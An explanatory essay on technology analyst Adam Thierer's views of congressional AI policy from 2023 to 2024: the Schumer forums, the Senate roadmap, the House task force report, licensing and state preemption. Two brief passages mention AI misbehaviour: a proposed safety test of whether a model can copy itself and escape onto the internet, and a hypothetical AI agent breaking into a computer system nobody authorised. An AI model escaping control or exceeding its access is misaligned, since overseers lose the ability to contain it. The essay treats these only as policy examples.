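# Adam Thierer on Congress's AI plans: the Schumer forums, the Senate roadmap and the House task force report

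## Background: three congressional efforts and Thierer's starting point

Between June 2023 and December 2024, the United States Congress made three broad attempts to work out a policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, proposed a framework and convened a series of meetings with experts. He and three other senators then wrote a policy roadmap, and a bipartisan task force in the House of Representatives produced a long report. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, commented on all three.

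Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, and has served on the AI commission of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. He has followed digital policy since 1991 and regularly testifies before Congress and state legislatures, according to his R Street staff biography, *Adam Thierer*.

### The three efforts

Schumer began with a speech on 21 June 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a national security think tank. In the speech (CSIS, 2023), he offered a set of principles called SAFE Innovation and complained that ordinary hearings, with five minutes of questions per member, were too slow for the subject. He promised to hold "AI Insight Forums" instead, where developers, scientists, labor leaders and skeptics would debate the subject together. Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Todd Young and Mike Rounds,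 both Republicans, led the work with him. He left the drafting of legislation to the committees. The group held nine forums that autumn, the last on 6 December.

The same four senators released their 31-page policy roadmap on 15 May 2024. Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024) summarized it that day in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*. The roadmap drew on forums in which more than 150 experts took part. In it, the senators listed spending they supported, topics on which committees should consider legislation, and questions that needed more study.

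In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries announced an AI task force on 20 February 2024. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was its chair, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was its co-chair. The members heard witnesses, including Thierer, in closed sessions. On 17 December 2024 they published a 273-page report with 66 findings and 85 recommendations.

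None of the three efforts was a bill, and none required companies to change anything. Thierer was therefore mostly judging the direction of policy. He could see which ideas senior members of both parties were willing to endorse publicly and which they had dropped.

### Two policy defaults

Thierer published his own standard before the three congressional efforts began. *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (Thierer, 2023) argues that lawmakers have to choose a "policy default", the rule an innovator faces before releasing a product. Under permissionless innovation, the default he defends, a company may launch a new technology without prior approval, and government deals with harms as they appear. Under the precautionary principle, the company must hold the technology back until it has shown that it is safe enough. Thierer compares the choice to a criminal trial: innovation is either innocent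 until proven guilty or guilty until proven innocent. In practice, the defaults differ in who carries the burden of proof and when.

His case for the first default rests on opportunity cost. The public rarely counts the loss when a regulator keeps a product off the market, because there are no identifiable victims for courts and reporters to find, as there are with a faulty product. Thierer's evidence comes from twentieth-century communications, where the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided through licenses who could broadcast. In the 1950s, he argues, the commission's preference for local stations held back DuMont, an aspiring national television network, and viewers waited about thirty years for a fourth network, Fox. An economist who proposed auctioning the airwaves was ridiculed at an FCC hearing in 1959, and the commission did not adopt auctions until the 1990s. The computing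 industry, which Thierer describes as "born free", had no such regulator, so Steve Jobs and Bill Gates needed no license to sell a new machine or program.

Thierer still leaves a role for law. His study lists the remedies that remain once a product is on the market: recalls by safety agencies, consumer protection suits by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), product liability and contract claims, and the fear of losing customers. He concedes that serious privacy and security problems arose as the internet grew and that some are still unsolved, but he argues that rules written in advance could not have prevented them all without stunting the internet.

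The argument is strongest where harm appears early, has an identifiable source and leaves someone able to sue or order a recall. It is much weaker for rare disasters. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, raised that difficulty with Thierer on a podcast in December 2024 (Frazier, Thierer and Patja, *Adam Thierer on the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI's Report*). Frazier pointed out that people worried about AI safety may grant that the worst outcomes are unlikely and still think they deserve special attention, because they could end humanity. Thierer answered that such concerns were hypothetical, had "no basis in reality" and owed a good deal to science fiction. He disputed the probability of these outcomes but did not address the other half of the objection, that lawsuits and recalls are no use after a harm of that size.

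There are also many options between his two defaults. A rule might require testing only for the most powerful systems, or only for uses such as hiring and lending. The existing agencies Thierer wants to rely on include the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which already requires approval before a company sells a new drug. Leaving AI to those agencies would keep the precautionary principle in force wherever they already apply it.

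Thierer worries that the modest requirements of a middle-ground approach will grow. His example is the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which requires federal agencies to write an impact statement before major projects. Those statements were once a few pages long. According to figures he cites, they now average more than 600 pages, plus appendices of over 1,000, and take four and a half years. Some academics had proposed the act as a model for algorithmic impact assessments, which are required reviews of an AI system's likely harms, often done before anyone uses it. A review that long would hardly work for software that changes weekly. But the comparison applies less to a law that requires companies to file an assessment with a regulator, as the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 would have, than to one that makes them wait for the regulator's approval.

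### The 1997 Framework

Thierer wants Congress to copy the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which the Clinton administration published in July 1997. The Framework was a statement of executive policy, not a statute. In a directive printed in the White House's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997), President Bill Clinton told the heads of departments and agencies to let its principles guide their actions on electronic commerce.

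The first of the five principles was that the private sector should lead, and the second was that governments should avoid undue restrictions on online trade. Third, where government had to act, it should aim for a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple legal environment". Fourth, officials should respect the internet's decentralized character and not assume that old telephone and broadcasting rules fit it. Fifth, the same legal principles should hold across state, national and international borders. The phrase "light touch", which people now use for this whole approach, appears in a November 1998 joint statement with Australia (White House, 1998).

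Thierer credits three decisions of the 1990s with American dominance of the digital economy: the Framework, the opening of the internet to commercial use, and Section 230, a provision of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 that shields online services from liability for what their users post. According to official figures he cites, the digital economy made up 10.3 percent of US gross domestic product in 2021 and provided 8 million jobs. In written testimony to a House subcommittee in March 2024, he added that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies were American, while it was difficult to name any from Europe, which had chosen much heavier regulation. On Frazier's podcast he called the contrast a natural experiment.

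This comparison is rough because Europe and the United States also differed in venture capital, language and the size of the market a start-up could reach from home, and it can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of regulation. The gap is large enough that regulation may well explain part of it, but a list of company headquarters can't show how much.

The Framework was also less hands-off than its reputation suggests. Its third principle was that government, where it needed to intervene, should ensure competition, protect privacy and intellectual property, prevent fraud and foster transparency. On electronic payments, the Framework warned that the market and industry self-regulation "alone may not fully address all issues". In a passage that anticipates the later dispute over state AI laws, the administration feared that inconsistent state and local taxes could stifle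 online trade and asked the states to agree on a uniform approach.

### The Judiciary hearing of May 2023

Five weeks before Schumer's speech, some senators had drawn the opposite lesson from the same history. On 16 May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, heard three witnesses: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

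Dick Durbin, the full committee's Democratic chair, recalled that government had once decided to get out of the way of online platforms. He listed the harms that followed, including child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales, and said he did not want to repeat the mistake. Thierer treats that 1990s policy as a model. Both can point to real results, since the policy helped American companies grow but left users with few ways to hold those companies to account.

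The remedy most discussed that day was licensing, which would require developers to get government approval before building or releasing an AI system. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, compared it to nuclear power, where a commission must license a plant before anyone can build it. Altman agreed and proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability, set safety tests and withdraw the license of any developer that failed to comply. One test might check whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Marcus wanted a safety review like the FDA's before any company released a system to 100 million people, and a monitoring agency with the power to recall it afterwards. The law firm Pillsbury counted Durbin, Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who supported a federal AI agency.

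Montgomery disagreed, saying IBM favored what she called precision regulation, with rules for particular uses of AI that are strictest where the risk is greatest, and no new agency for the technology as a whole. When Graham pressed her, she conceded that some AI tools might need a license. Mazie Hirono, a Democrat, said she could not imagine a licensing scheme broad enough for such a general tool. Altman told her he had future systems in mind, not the models available then.

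Thierer treated this hearing as the low point of the debate and measured later work in Congress against it. On the podcast with Frazier nineteen months later, he spoke of "hysterics" and recalled a senator saying that policy should start from the premise that AI "wants to kill us". According to the transcript, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, actually asked the witnesses to assume three things: that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that this might not stop them from regulating it in a way that hurt the technology, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use it to kill everyone. The danger Kennedy described was people using AI, and his second assumption is close to Thierer's own complaint about Congress. Thierer also remembered the licensing proposals as covering AI in general. That is a fair description of Graham's questions, but Altman's plan applied only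 above a capability threshold. The hearing was somewhat less extreme than Thierer later made it sound, so the progress Congress made after it looks slightly smaller.

### Alternatives to licensing

Thierer and a co-author replied to the hearing within weeks in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, which made two objections to a new agency. The first was that a single AI regulator would become a "shadow legislator" for the whole economy, because AI has uses in every industry and the knowledge needed to judge a medical device has little to do with that needed for a music app. This objection works better against a regulator of all AI than against a body that only tests the most powerful models, whose work requires mainly technical expertise. Thierer and his co-author grant that AI has a common core of technical knowledge. The second objection was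 that established companies would help write the first rules and could use them to raise their rivals' costs. This objection is clearly strong when the head of a leading AI company is the one asking for licenses.

They wanted sectoral regulation, in which each agency oversees AI in the field it already knows. If the software in a self-driving car proves dangerous, for instance, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall, as it would for bad brakes. At the hearing, Chris Coons, a Democrat, objected that the existing regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they would need, and Montgomery, who was arguing for them, agreed.

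Thierer would fill many of the remaining gaps with soft law, his term for voluntary standards, best practices and guidelines, often negotiated among companies, experts and government. In January 2023, for example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, issued the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding and reducing risks. Such a guide is quick to revise, but companies are free to ignore it. Schumer raised this problem in his June speech, saying that companies might not adopt guardrails on their own if their competitors do not have to.

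The last term, preemption, means that Congress overrides state law on a subject. It comes in two forms. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states add stricter rules, as with the minimum wage, which many states set above the federal level. A federal ceiling prohibits stricter state rules. For example, once the federal government has set a safety standard for some aspect of a car's performance, a state generally cannot demand a tougher one from manufacturers.

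In March 2023 Thierer warned of a "patchwork" of state and local AI rules, and by late May he and his co-author had counted more than 80 state and local bills, pending or enacted, to regulate or study AI. Marcus, who disagreed with him about nearly everything else, had made a similar point to the senators, saying that if Missouri and California set different rules, companies might have to train expensive models more than once. A federal floor would not solve that problem, because states could still add different rules. A ceiling would, but if Congress sets one without much of a federal standard, it removes the state protections and puts little in their place.

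## Thierer on the Senate: Schumer's framework, the forums and the roadmap

### The SAFE framework

Schumer's speech of June 2023 proposed a set of goals for AI law and a new procedure for writing it. He put innovation first, but argued that people who did not trust AI to be safe would slow its development or halt it. He therefore added four other goals, whose initials spell SAFE:

- Security covered both the nation and its workers. Schumer wanted to keep foreign adversaries and extortionists from misusing AI. He also feared for people's jobs, and recalled that Congress had been far too slow to help the towns that globalization emptied.
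- Accountability covered the conduct of companies. His examples included tracking children, exploiting people with addictions, racial bias in hiring, and using artists' work without credit or payment.
- Foundations meant democracy, and elections above all. He expected campaigns to use fabricated footage of their opponents as early as 2024.
- Explainability meant that a user could find out why an AI system gave one answer and not another. Schumer called it perhaps the greatest challenge of all.

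Schumer thought hearings were too slow. He also argued that Congress had decades of experience with labor, health care and defense but almost none with AI. According to the CSIS transcript, he said that even experts were unsure which questions lawmakers should ask. He hoped the forums would do "years of work in a matter of months" but warned that success was not guaranteed.

### The argument from existing law

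The R Street Institute published Thierer's reply, *The Schumer AI Framework and the Future of Emerging Tech Policymaking*, six days later. He feared that the country was abandoning permissionless innovation. He first criticized Schumer's warning that, without guardrails, Americans risked living in "a total free-for-all".

Thierer answered that many laws already applied to AI. He cited the same recalls, consumer protection powers and liability claims as in his earlier study. He also named six federal agencies that had begun to consider AI, including the FTC, the FDA and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against discrimination at work. States have their own consumer protection statutes, and Thierer expected the courts to adapt old doctrines such as negligence to new cases. Companies and experts had also developed voluntary standards. He acknowledged that gaps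 might remain, but wanted government to use its existing powers before adding new ones. He thought some agencies might already be regulating AI too aggressively.

Thierer had a point, because Schumer did tell his audience that "in many ways, we're starting from scratch". But Thierer also read too much into the speech. He took the phrase "all-of-the-above approach" as a sign that a lot of regulation was coming, when Schumer had used it to say that Congress needed forums as well as hearings. Schumer also did not propose a new agency.

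### Explainability

Thierer's second objection was to Schumer's wish to "break open AI's black box". He agreed that some transparency is sensible, but argued that nobody can make an algorithm perfectly explainable and that a law requiring this before launch would cause delays and heavy compliance costs. He wanted rules to address what a system does, not how its makers design it.

It is technically difficult to explain why a large AI model gave a particular answer, because the model works it out with billions of numbers acquired in training and there is no programmer-written rule to look up. Schumer knew this and asked for less than perfect transparency. He said that ordinary users did not need to know a system's inner workings and that forcing companies to reveal trade secrets would be harmful. He wanted companies to tell users, in simple terms, why they got an answer and where it came from.

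Even that may be too much to require. A system can give a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it computed its answer, and the user would have no way to tell. Naming the documents an answer draws on is easier. So Thierer was right to doubt a general mandate, although he argued against a stricter one than Schumer had described.

His objection also fits poorly with his trust in existing law, because some existing laws already require explanations. For instance, a lender that rejects a loan application must be able to give the applicant specific reasons, whatever software it used. If Congress leaves such laws alone, as Thierer recommends, using an opaque system may be illegal for some purposes.

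### The forums

Thierer usually supports multistakeholderism, the negotiated soft law that governs much of the internet. Schumer's forums resembled it, but he argued that they were different because they were meant to lead to binding legislation. He compared them to expert advisory committees that fill in the details of a law for Congress. He also doubted that they would remove the usual obstacles, since every interest group would want a seat.

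In practice they were looser than an advisory committee. In its roadmap, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, as Schumer and his three colleagues called themselves, described the senators as moderators who let experts challenge one another. After an opening session, each forum had its own subject:

- innovation
- the workforce
- high-impact uses of AI
- elections
- privacy and liability
- transparency and copyright
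- AI risks
- national security

The experts gave their views and submitted written statements, but they did not draft a law.

The concern about access was fair, and the attendance lists in the roadmap partly support it. Of the 31 people at the first forum, 16 came from technology companies, counting Bill Gates, the former head of Microsoft. They included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. Three union presidents and three representatives of civil rights groups also attended. The second forum was more balanced. Its attendees included the head of the NAACP, several academics and Max Tegmark, a prominent advocate of AI safety, as well as investors and founders.

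### Blocking points and narrow bills

Thierer's most practical advice was to avoid one large bill. Every topic added to a bill brings in more committees and interest groups, each of which can block it or load it with unrelated demands. He pointed out that Congress had failed for years to pass laws on data privacy and driverless cars, even though both parties wanted them. He concluded that a comprehensive AI act or a new agency was unlikely soon.

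He developed the point that October in the R Street Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023). Lawmakers could not even agree on a definition of AI, he wrote, and talk of superintelligence was taking attention from proposals that might work. He quoted Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, who feared that overreach would leave Congress with "goose eggs", or nothing at all. Across the two pieces Thierer listed a range of bills and ideas that he thought had a better chance:

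| Subject | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Keep AI out of launch systems |
| Elections | Require disclosure of AI in political advertising |
| Policing | Limit facial recognition and software that predicts crime |
| Research | Give researchers low-cost computing power (the CREATE AI Act) |
| Safety standards | Let companies certify themselves against federal standards, with limited enforcement (a bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar) |
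| Biosecurity | Assess the risks AI poses to public health |
| Government use | Make agencies disclose their use of AI and appoint chief AI officers |
| Education | Fund AI literacy teaching |
| Further study | Create an expert commission on how to regulate AI |

Several of these are regulations, so he was not asking Congress to do nothing, though he warned that some of them raised free speech concerns.

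As Thierer had forecast, Congress passed no comprehensive AI act before its term ended in January 2025. In September 2025, he testified at a House hearing on whether the country should have a nationwide AI strategy (Thierer, 2025). When the Trump administration later proposed a federal framework, he predicted that Democratic opposition could make a bill "very hard" to pass (R Street Institute, *Chilly reception from Democrats signals challenges for Trump's US AI framework*).

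It was an easy forecast, though. In his running list of publications, Thierer (2022) titles his prediction for 2024 "My 2024 Tech Policy Prediction is Same as Always: No Legislative Action". In GZERO Media's *Chuck Schumer's light-touch plan for AI*, Danny Hague of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also thought a comprehensive law was unlikely in 2024.

The explanation behind the forecast is less secure, because narrow bills often failed too. The CREATE AI Act had sponsors in both parties and did not pass in that Congress. Narrow bills have fewer opponents, but a single determined opponent may still defeat them. Thierer's own example, driverless car legislation, was exactly the kind of narrow measure he recommends, yet by his account truck drivers and trial lawyers were enough to stop it.

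The best evidence for his advice came in 2025, when Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* explains that the act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. The act, which was not on either of Thierer's lists, covers one harm and had support from both parties.

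### The roadmap

The roadmap of May 2024 was much closer to Thierer's position than the speech was. The four senators sent nearly every question to the Senate's regular committees, usually with a request to "consider" or "explore" legislation. Their firmest commitment was to raise federal spending on AI innovation outside defense to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, the level a national commission had recommended. They also supported a strong federal privacy law that would limit the data companies collect, give consumers rights over it and regulate data brokers.

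The senators took an approach similar to Thierer's by starting with existing law. They said consumer protection and civil rights laws must apply to AI, and asked each committee to look for gaps and fill them as needed. They also asked for a report on federal laws and regulations that affect AI innovation, which could help identify rules that hold it back, as Thierer wants to do.

Schumer had wanted Congress to make explainability a top priority, but the roadmap only asked committees to explore "if and when" a requirement might be necessary. The senators did warn that where the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works, an opaque one "may be unacceptable". Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who went through the roadmap line by line in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, took this to mean that companies would get no exemption for black boxes. He also noted that the senators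 had not said how much of the $32 billion each item on their long list would get.

The day after the roadmap's release, Thierer published an essay about it subtitled "A Move Toward Policy Normalcy?" The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Senate AI Working Group's Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered* reports his main observation, that the senators had largely avoided a broad AI agency and mandatory licensing or auditing. The institute, which also favors free markets, called the change a positive development. Only eight months earlier, Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed both a new agency and licenses for high-powered systems.

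The word "largely" is needed because the senators asked committees to work out when the government should require companies to test a model before release. They also favored a "capabilities-focused" approach, in which the rules for a system depend on what it can do. The roadmap left open whether an official would have to approve the test results, a step that would make such a requirement close to a license.

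The Senate roadmap also contained no plan to override state AI laws. Two days after its release, Colorado's governor signed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination. Thierer complained in the R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* that Congress had done nothing about the growing patchwork of state laws.

### The case against the roadmap

Most published reactions to the roadmap were hostile, as the title of Miller and Hendrix (2024), *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, indicates. The critics agreed with Thierer that the roadmap imposed few obligations on companies, but they thought this was its main fault.

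Kak and Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the forums a "stalling tactic". They argued that the evidence of harm was already plentiful and that Congress had diverted the pressure to act into a closed process dominated by industry. When the process ended, little of the session was left for passing laws. Civil society groups also issued a "shadow report" arguing that the roadmap lacked protections for the public. Kak and Myers West wanted companies to show that their products are safe before releasing them, according to Reason's *Senate's AI Roadmap Released* (2024). The libertarian magazine, which shares Thierer's outlook, was relieved that the senators had not adopted this precautionary principle.

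Maya Wiley, a civil rights leader who had attended the first forum, told The Hill that the focus on innovation overshadowed real harms and that the country needed "preventive guardrails". Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group whose president had testified at the privacy forum, thought the forums had educated lawmakers but found the roadmap weak or silent on important public interests.

Groups worried about catastrophe had a different complaint. The Center for AI Policy's *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) said the roadmap "has no destination". Mowshowitz observed that extreme risks were discussed in at most part of the last two forums. He was more positive about the spending list because it included money for the government's AI Safety Institute and other testing work that he considered badly underfunded.

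Kevin Frazier later made a similar criticism on the podcast where he interviewed Thierer. Frazier and colleagues record him comparing the roadmap to an eight-page policy school memo without "a ton of substance". The roadmap's recommendations fill sixteen pages. Thierer did not address the remark, so it should not be counted as his view.

The charge of stalling is hard to prove. Congress had failed for years to pass a privacy law through ordinary hearings, so it might well have failed on AI without the forums. The critics' complaint about the result is better supported. After a year of work, the senators had described many harms in detail but still had no bill of their own that would prevent them.

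### Does existing law cover the harms?

Thierer and his critics disagree most about whether existing law is good enough. His case is strong where AI is a new way of committing an old wrong. Fraud is illegal whether a person or a chatbot writes the message. The FDA has overseen computerized medicine for about 15 to 20 years, as he said on the podcast, and laws on cars also apply to driverless cars.

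Intimate deepfakes are the clearest counterexample. Many older laws on intimate images assumed a real photograph, and Section 230 generally protected the platform where a stranger posted a fake, so a victim could have nobody they could realistically sue. Thierer conceded in December 2024 that some of these new capabilities "transcend old laws". The TAKE IT DOWN Act, passed in 2025, filled part of the gap, though it gives victims no right to sue for damages.

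In other cases the law forbids the harm but is difficult to enforce. An employer may not reject applicants because of their race, whether a manager or a program sorts the applications. But an applicant who never learns that software scored her has no reason to complain, and even if she learns of it, she may be unable to show how it reached its result. The senators saw this problem and asked committees to ensure that regulators could get the information they need to enforce existing law, and to consider testing and transparency requirements for high-risk uses. Mandatory audits would also produce that evidence, but Thierer opposes them.

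His position also depends on agencies being willing to act. In an essay attached to his testimony before the Joint Economic Committee on 4 June 2024, Thierer (2024) complained that the Biden administration was encouraging agencies to expand their AI ambitions without authority from Congress. That objection may be legally sound, but it is hard to cite the agencies' powers as a reason not to pass new laws and also object when they stretch those powers to cover AI.

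In the same testimony he asked Congress to have all 439 federal departments review their rules, to find any that overburden AI and to see which concerns existing rules already cover. Congress could then fill the gaps with "targeted remedies". Martin Heinrich, who chaired the hearing, had just signed a roadmap asking Senate committees for a similar search. Thierer and AI Now differed mainly over what should happen in the meantime. He wanted a moratorium on new AI rules, while AI Now wanted companies to prove their products safe.

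## Thierer on the House task force report

When House leaders announced their AI task force in February 2024, Thierer called its two leaders a "wise choice". In the R Street Institute's *Wider House Foray Into AI Policymaking Prompts Praise, Doubt*, he said a smart task force would tell Congress to divide AI policy into smaller parts and look for gaps in each. He set out ten principles for the task force's members in the R Street Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force* and later testified before them. In their December 2024 report, the members agreed with most of his advice, except on one point he considered serious.

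### The ten principles

Five of the principles were about how to regulate. Thierer wanted Congress to keep the freedom to innovate as its default, as in the 1997 Framework, and to rely on standards that companies and other parties negotiate and revise. He also wanted it to regulate by sector, after making an inventory of the powers agencies already have, and to judge AI systems by their results. Finally, he wanted it to define AI consistently and not require every system to be explainable.

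Thierer asked Congress to preempt state and local rules that would obstruct a national market, and to preserve Section 230 and ideally extend it to AI systems that generate text and images. He wanted more money and training, where needed, for the agencies that pursue fraud and other crimes involving AI. He also wanted the United States to welcome foreign talent, companies and investment, and to weigh AI's importance for national security, especially in competition with China.

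The task force adopted most of the advice on method. Its 24 members were split evenly between the parties, according to DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024). They favored regulating by sector and in small steps, called AI critical to national security, and wanted existing regulators to have the tools and expertise to oversee it.

The task force was more cautious than Thierer on two points. It called for more transparency and for human oversight of AI, which are partly rules about how a system operates and not only about its results, and it recommended a study on state laws. It gave little attention to his requests on Section 230 and skilled immigration, and none of the report's 15 chapters is about either subject.

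The overlap does not show that Thierer persuaded anyone. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby on whose AI commission he had served, said much the same in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024), where it found the report close to its own call for a "sector-specific, risk-based approach".

### What he praised, and his main complaint

Thierer discussed the report with Kevin Frazier about a day after its release. He began with its tone, which he found sober and balanced compared with the Judiciary hearing of May 2023, and said that "the adults have entered the conversation". He thought the tone mattered because entrepreneurs and investors take signals from how lawmakers talk. He also told Frazier and colleagues that "flexible" or "flexibility" appears more than 20 times in the report. That is roughly once every thirteen pages in a 273-page document,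 and it is weak evidence of what Congress would do.

The commitment to small steps is better evidence. Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024) reports that, at the press conference, Obernolte called it "foolish" to think Congress could finish regulating AI with a single large law. Thierer agreed, though he admitted that a decentralized approach is messy and frustrates people who want a single solution.

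The report was one of the small steps. By its own count it makes 89 recommendations, although Frazier put the number at 85. The official announcement, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, 2024), describes them only as recommendations that "may be appropriate". Task force members said they had not fully explored several important subjects, including antitrust, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

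Thierer particularly liked the report's test of novelty, under which lawmakers first ask whether AI has created a problem that existing law cannot handle or has only changed a familiar one. He counted intimate deepfakes made without consent as a new problem and driverless cars, which car laws already cover, as a familiar one.

The test helps sort easy cases but is less useful when an old wrong has a new kind of cause, such as when an AI agent breaks into a computer system that nobody told it to enter. Hacking is an old crime, but laws against it generally depend on what a person intended. The test also doesn't always favor less regulation. The Center for AI Policy, which wants stronger safety rules, welcomed the same passage because the task force acknowledged that some AI risks are "truly new".

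Thierer expected the quickest agreement on energy. The task force had linked AI and the power supply to each other and to national security, and had called a robust grid "a necessity". He hoped this would help revive nuclear power, but expected Democrats to raise questions about climate and total energy consumption. He also thought health care and farming would be popular, since members of both parties like the idea of cheaper medicine and more productive farms. He was less sure what Congress would do about farming beyond spending more on it.

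Thierer's main complaint was about preemption. The task force recommended only a study of the question, which he called "chickening out", and in Iyer and Hendrix (2024), *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, he said that the report "completely punts" on the growing patchwork of state and local rules. Few members apart from Obernolte had been interested when he asked them for a federal ceiling on state regulation. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that also favors a national framework, was more generous and credited the report with explaining the benefits of such a framework. These assessments can both be accurate, because lawmakers can explain what preemption would achieve without agreeing to enact it.

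### Regulating outcomes

Thierer got what he considers the most important idea in AI regulation from Obernolte, who has a graduate degree in AI and was a successful video game entrepreneur. In June 2023 Obernolte wrote in *The Ripon Forum*, a Republican journal, that Congress should avoid mandates "that stifle innovation by focusing on mechanisms instead of on outcomes". Thierer took this up the same month in the R Street Institute's *The Most Important Principle for AI Regulation*. Rules about mechanisms cover the data, model and code that go into a product, while rules about outcomes cover what the finished product does. Thierer argues that regulators who inspect mechanisms are mostly guessing which part might cause harm, and that each inspection gives someone a chance to delay or veto the product.

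Thierer illustrates the principle with Tesla's "full self-driving" software. In February 2023 the federal highway safety agency had Tesla recall the software, and the company had to update more than 300,000 vehicles. The agency needed evidence that the cars could behave dangerously on the road, but it did not have to explain each calculation inside the software.

But Thierer treats what a rule examines and when it applies as one question. A crash test measures an outcome, and a carmaker can run it before selling any cars. Similarly, a developer can test before release whether a model will help someone attack a computer network, even if nobody understands how the model does it. A lawmaker could accept Obernolte's principle and still require such tests, an option that Thierer's two defaults leave out.

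Obernolte has since gone beyond a focus on outcomes. In 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would address catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, the bill covers public safety frameworks, as well as reports on models, the risks of using them internally, and incidents. It resembles the California, New York and Illinois laws that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.

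An incident report covers an outcome, while a safety framework covers how a company tests and controls its models, including before anyone has been hurt. Requiring companies to disclose these falls well short of requiring a license, but it shows that Thierer's closest ally on the task force no longer thinks a regulator should look only at results.

### The comparison with Europe

Thierer draws mainly on Europe for evidence that rules written in advance do lasting damage. By the time of the podcast, his count of American companies among the world's 25 largest digital firms by market value had risen to 19, and he counted only one European company. Of the 100 largest digital employers, 48 are American. Spotify is usually the best European example his audiences can name.

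Thierer blames several European laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. In testimony to a House subcommittee, he warned that American developers could be "squeezed" between a "Brussels Effect" of overzealous European regulation and a "Sacramento Effect" of excessive state and local rules.

The timing of the EU's laws is a problem for his argument. The GDPR took effect in 2018, and the EU adopted its main laws on large online platforms in 2022 and the AI Act in 2024. Google, Amazon and Facebook were already giants by 2018, so these laws cannot have created the American lead, though they may help to preserve it.

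The EU's 1995 data protection directive supports Thierer's account of the earlier period, but other European policy at the time was closer to the American approach. An EU directive from 2000 protected hosting companies from liability for users' illegal content that they did not know about. This protection is weaker than Section 230's, but it hardly treats innovators as guilty until proven innocent.

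The comparison also isn't a natural experiment, because the two places already differed before their policies diverged. Microsoft, Intel and IBM were already large American companies in the early 1990s, and new firms could draw on their engineers, investors and suppliers.

American companies make up 76 percent of Thierer's first list but 48 percent of his second, so their lead is much larger in market value than in the number of big employers. By his count, 19 of the 25 most valuable companies are American and one is European, which leaves five from other countries that have produced digital giants without the American framework.

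Thierer has a better argument about small companies. The cost of complying with a complicated law does not shrink in proportion to a firm's size. A large American company can hire lawyers to deal with the GDPR, while a European start-up may have to give up hiring an engineer to pay for them. Regulation could therefore plausibly widen a gap that began for other reasons.

The sources Thierer relies on do not measure how much regulation has held Europe back. In the footnotes to his September 2025 testimony, he cites a *Wall Street Journal* piece by Greg Ip titled "Europe Regulates Its Way to Last Place" and an article by Mohamed Moutii against Europe's precautionary principle. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to compare similar firms, some subject to a rule and some not, before and after it took effect.

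### Acting before or after harm

Reactions to the House report were friendlier than those to the Senate roadmap. The Center for AI Policy, which had said the roadmap had "no destination", commended the task force for a critical step forward. Access Now, a digital rights group, was encouraged by the report's attention to discrimination and privacy. But several of the groups that Iyer and Hendrix quote objected to waiting for evidence of harm and then acting within each sector, the approach Thierer liked most.

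Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media and technology, called that approach insufficient. She argued that "serious, preventable harms" would persist without basic guardrails, transparency requirements and attention to safety early in a product's design. As evidence, she said that lawmakers had held off on regulating social media more than 20 years earlier and that the public could now see the result. She wanted Congress to set at least a federal floor of protection and let states do more.

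Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute argued that the task force had described many harms but offered few meaningful remedies. She called the report "heavily tipped in favor of AI adoption", even in sectors where nobody had shown that large AI systems were worth having. She thought the passages on energy and national security, which Thierer praised, would speed up the construction of data centers and military use of AI, which already faced few obstacles in Congress.

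Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organization, identified a harder problem with waiting to act until AI systems are in use. The systems can develop arbitrary preferences unrelated to past discrimination. If such a system sorts tenants or job applicants, the unfair results may go "both undetected and uncorrected". Access Now proposed addressing this by requiring algorithmic impact assessments before a system is used.

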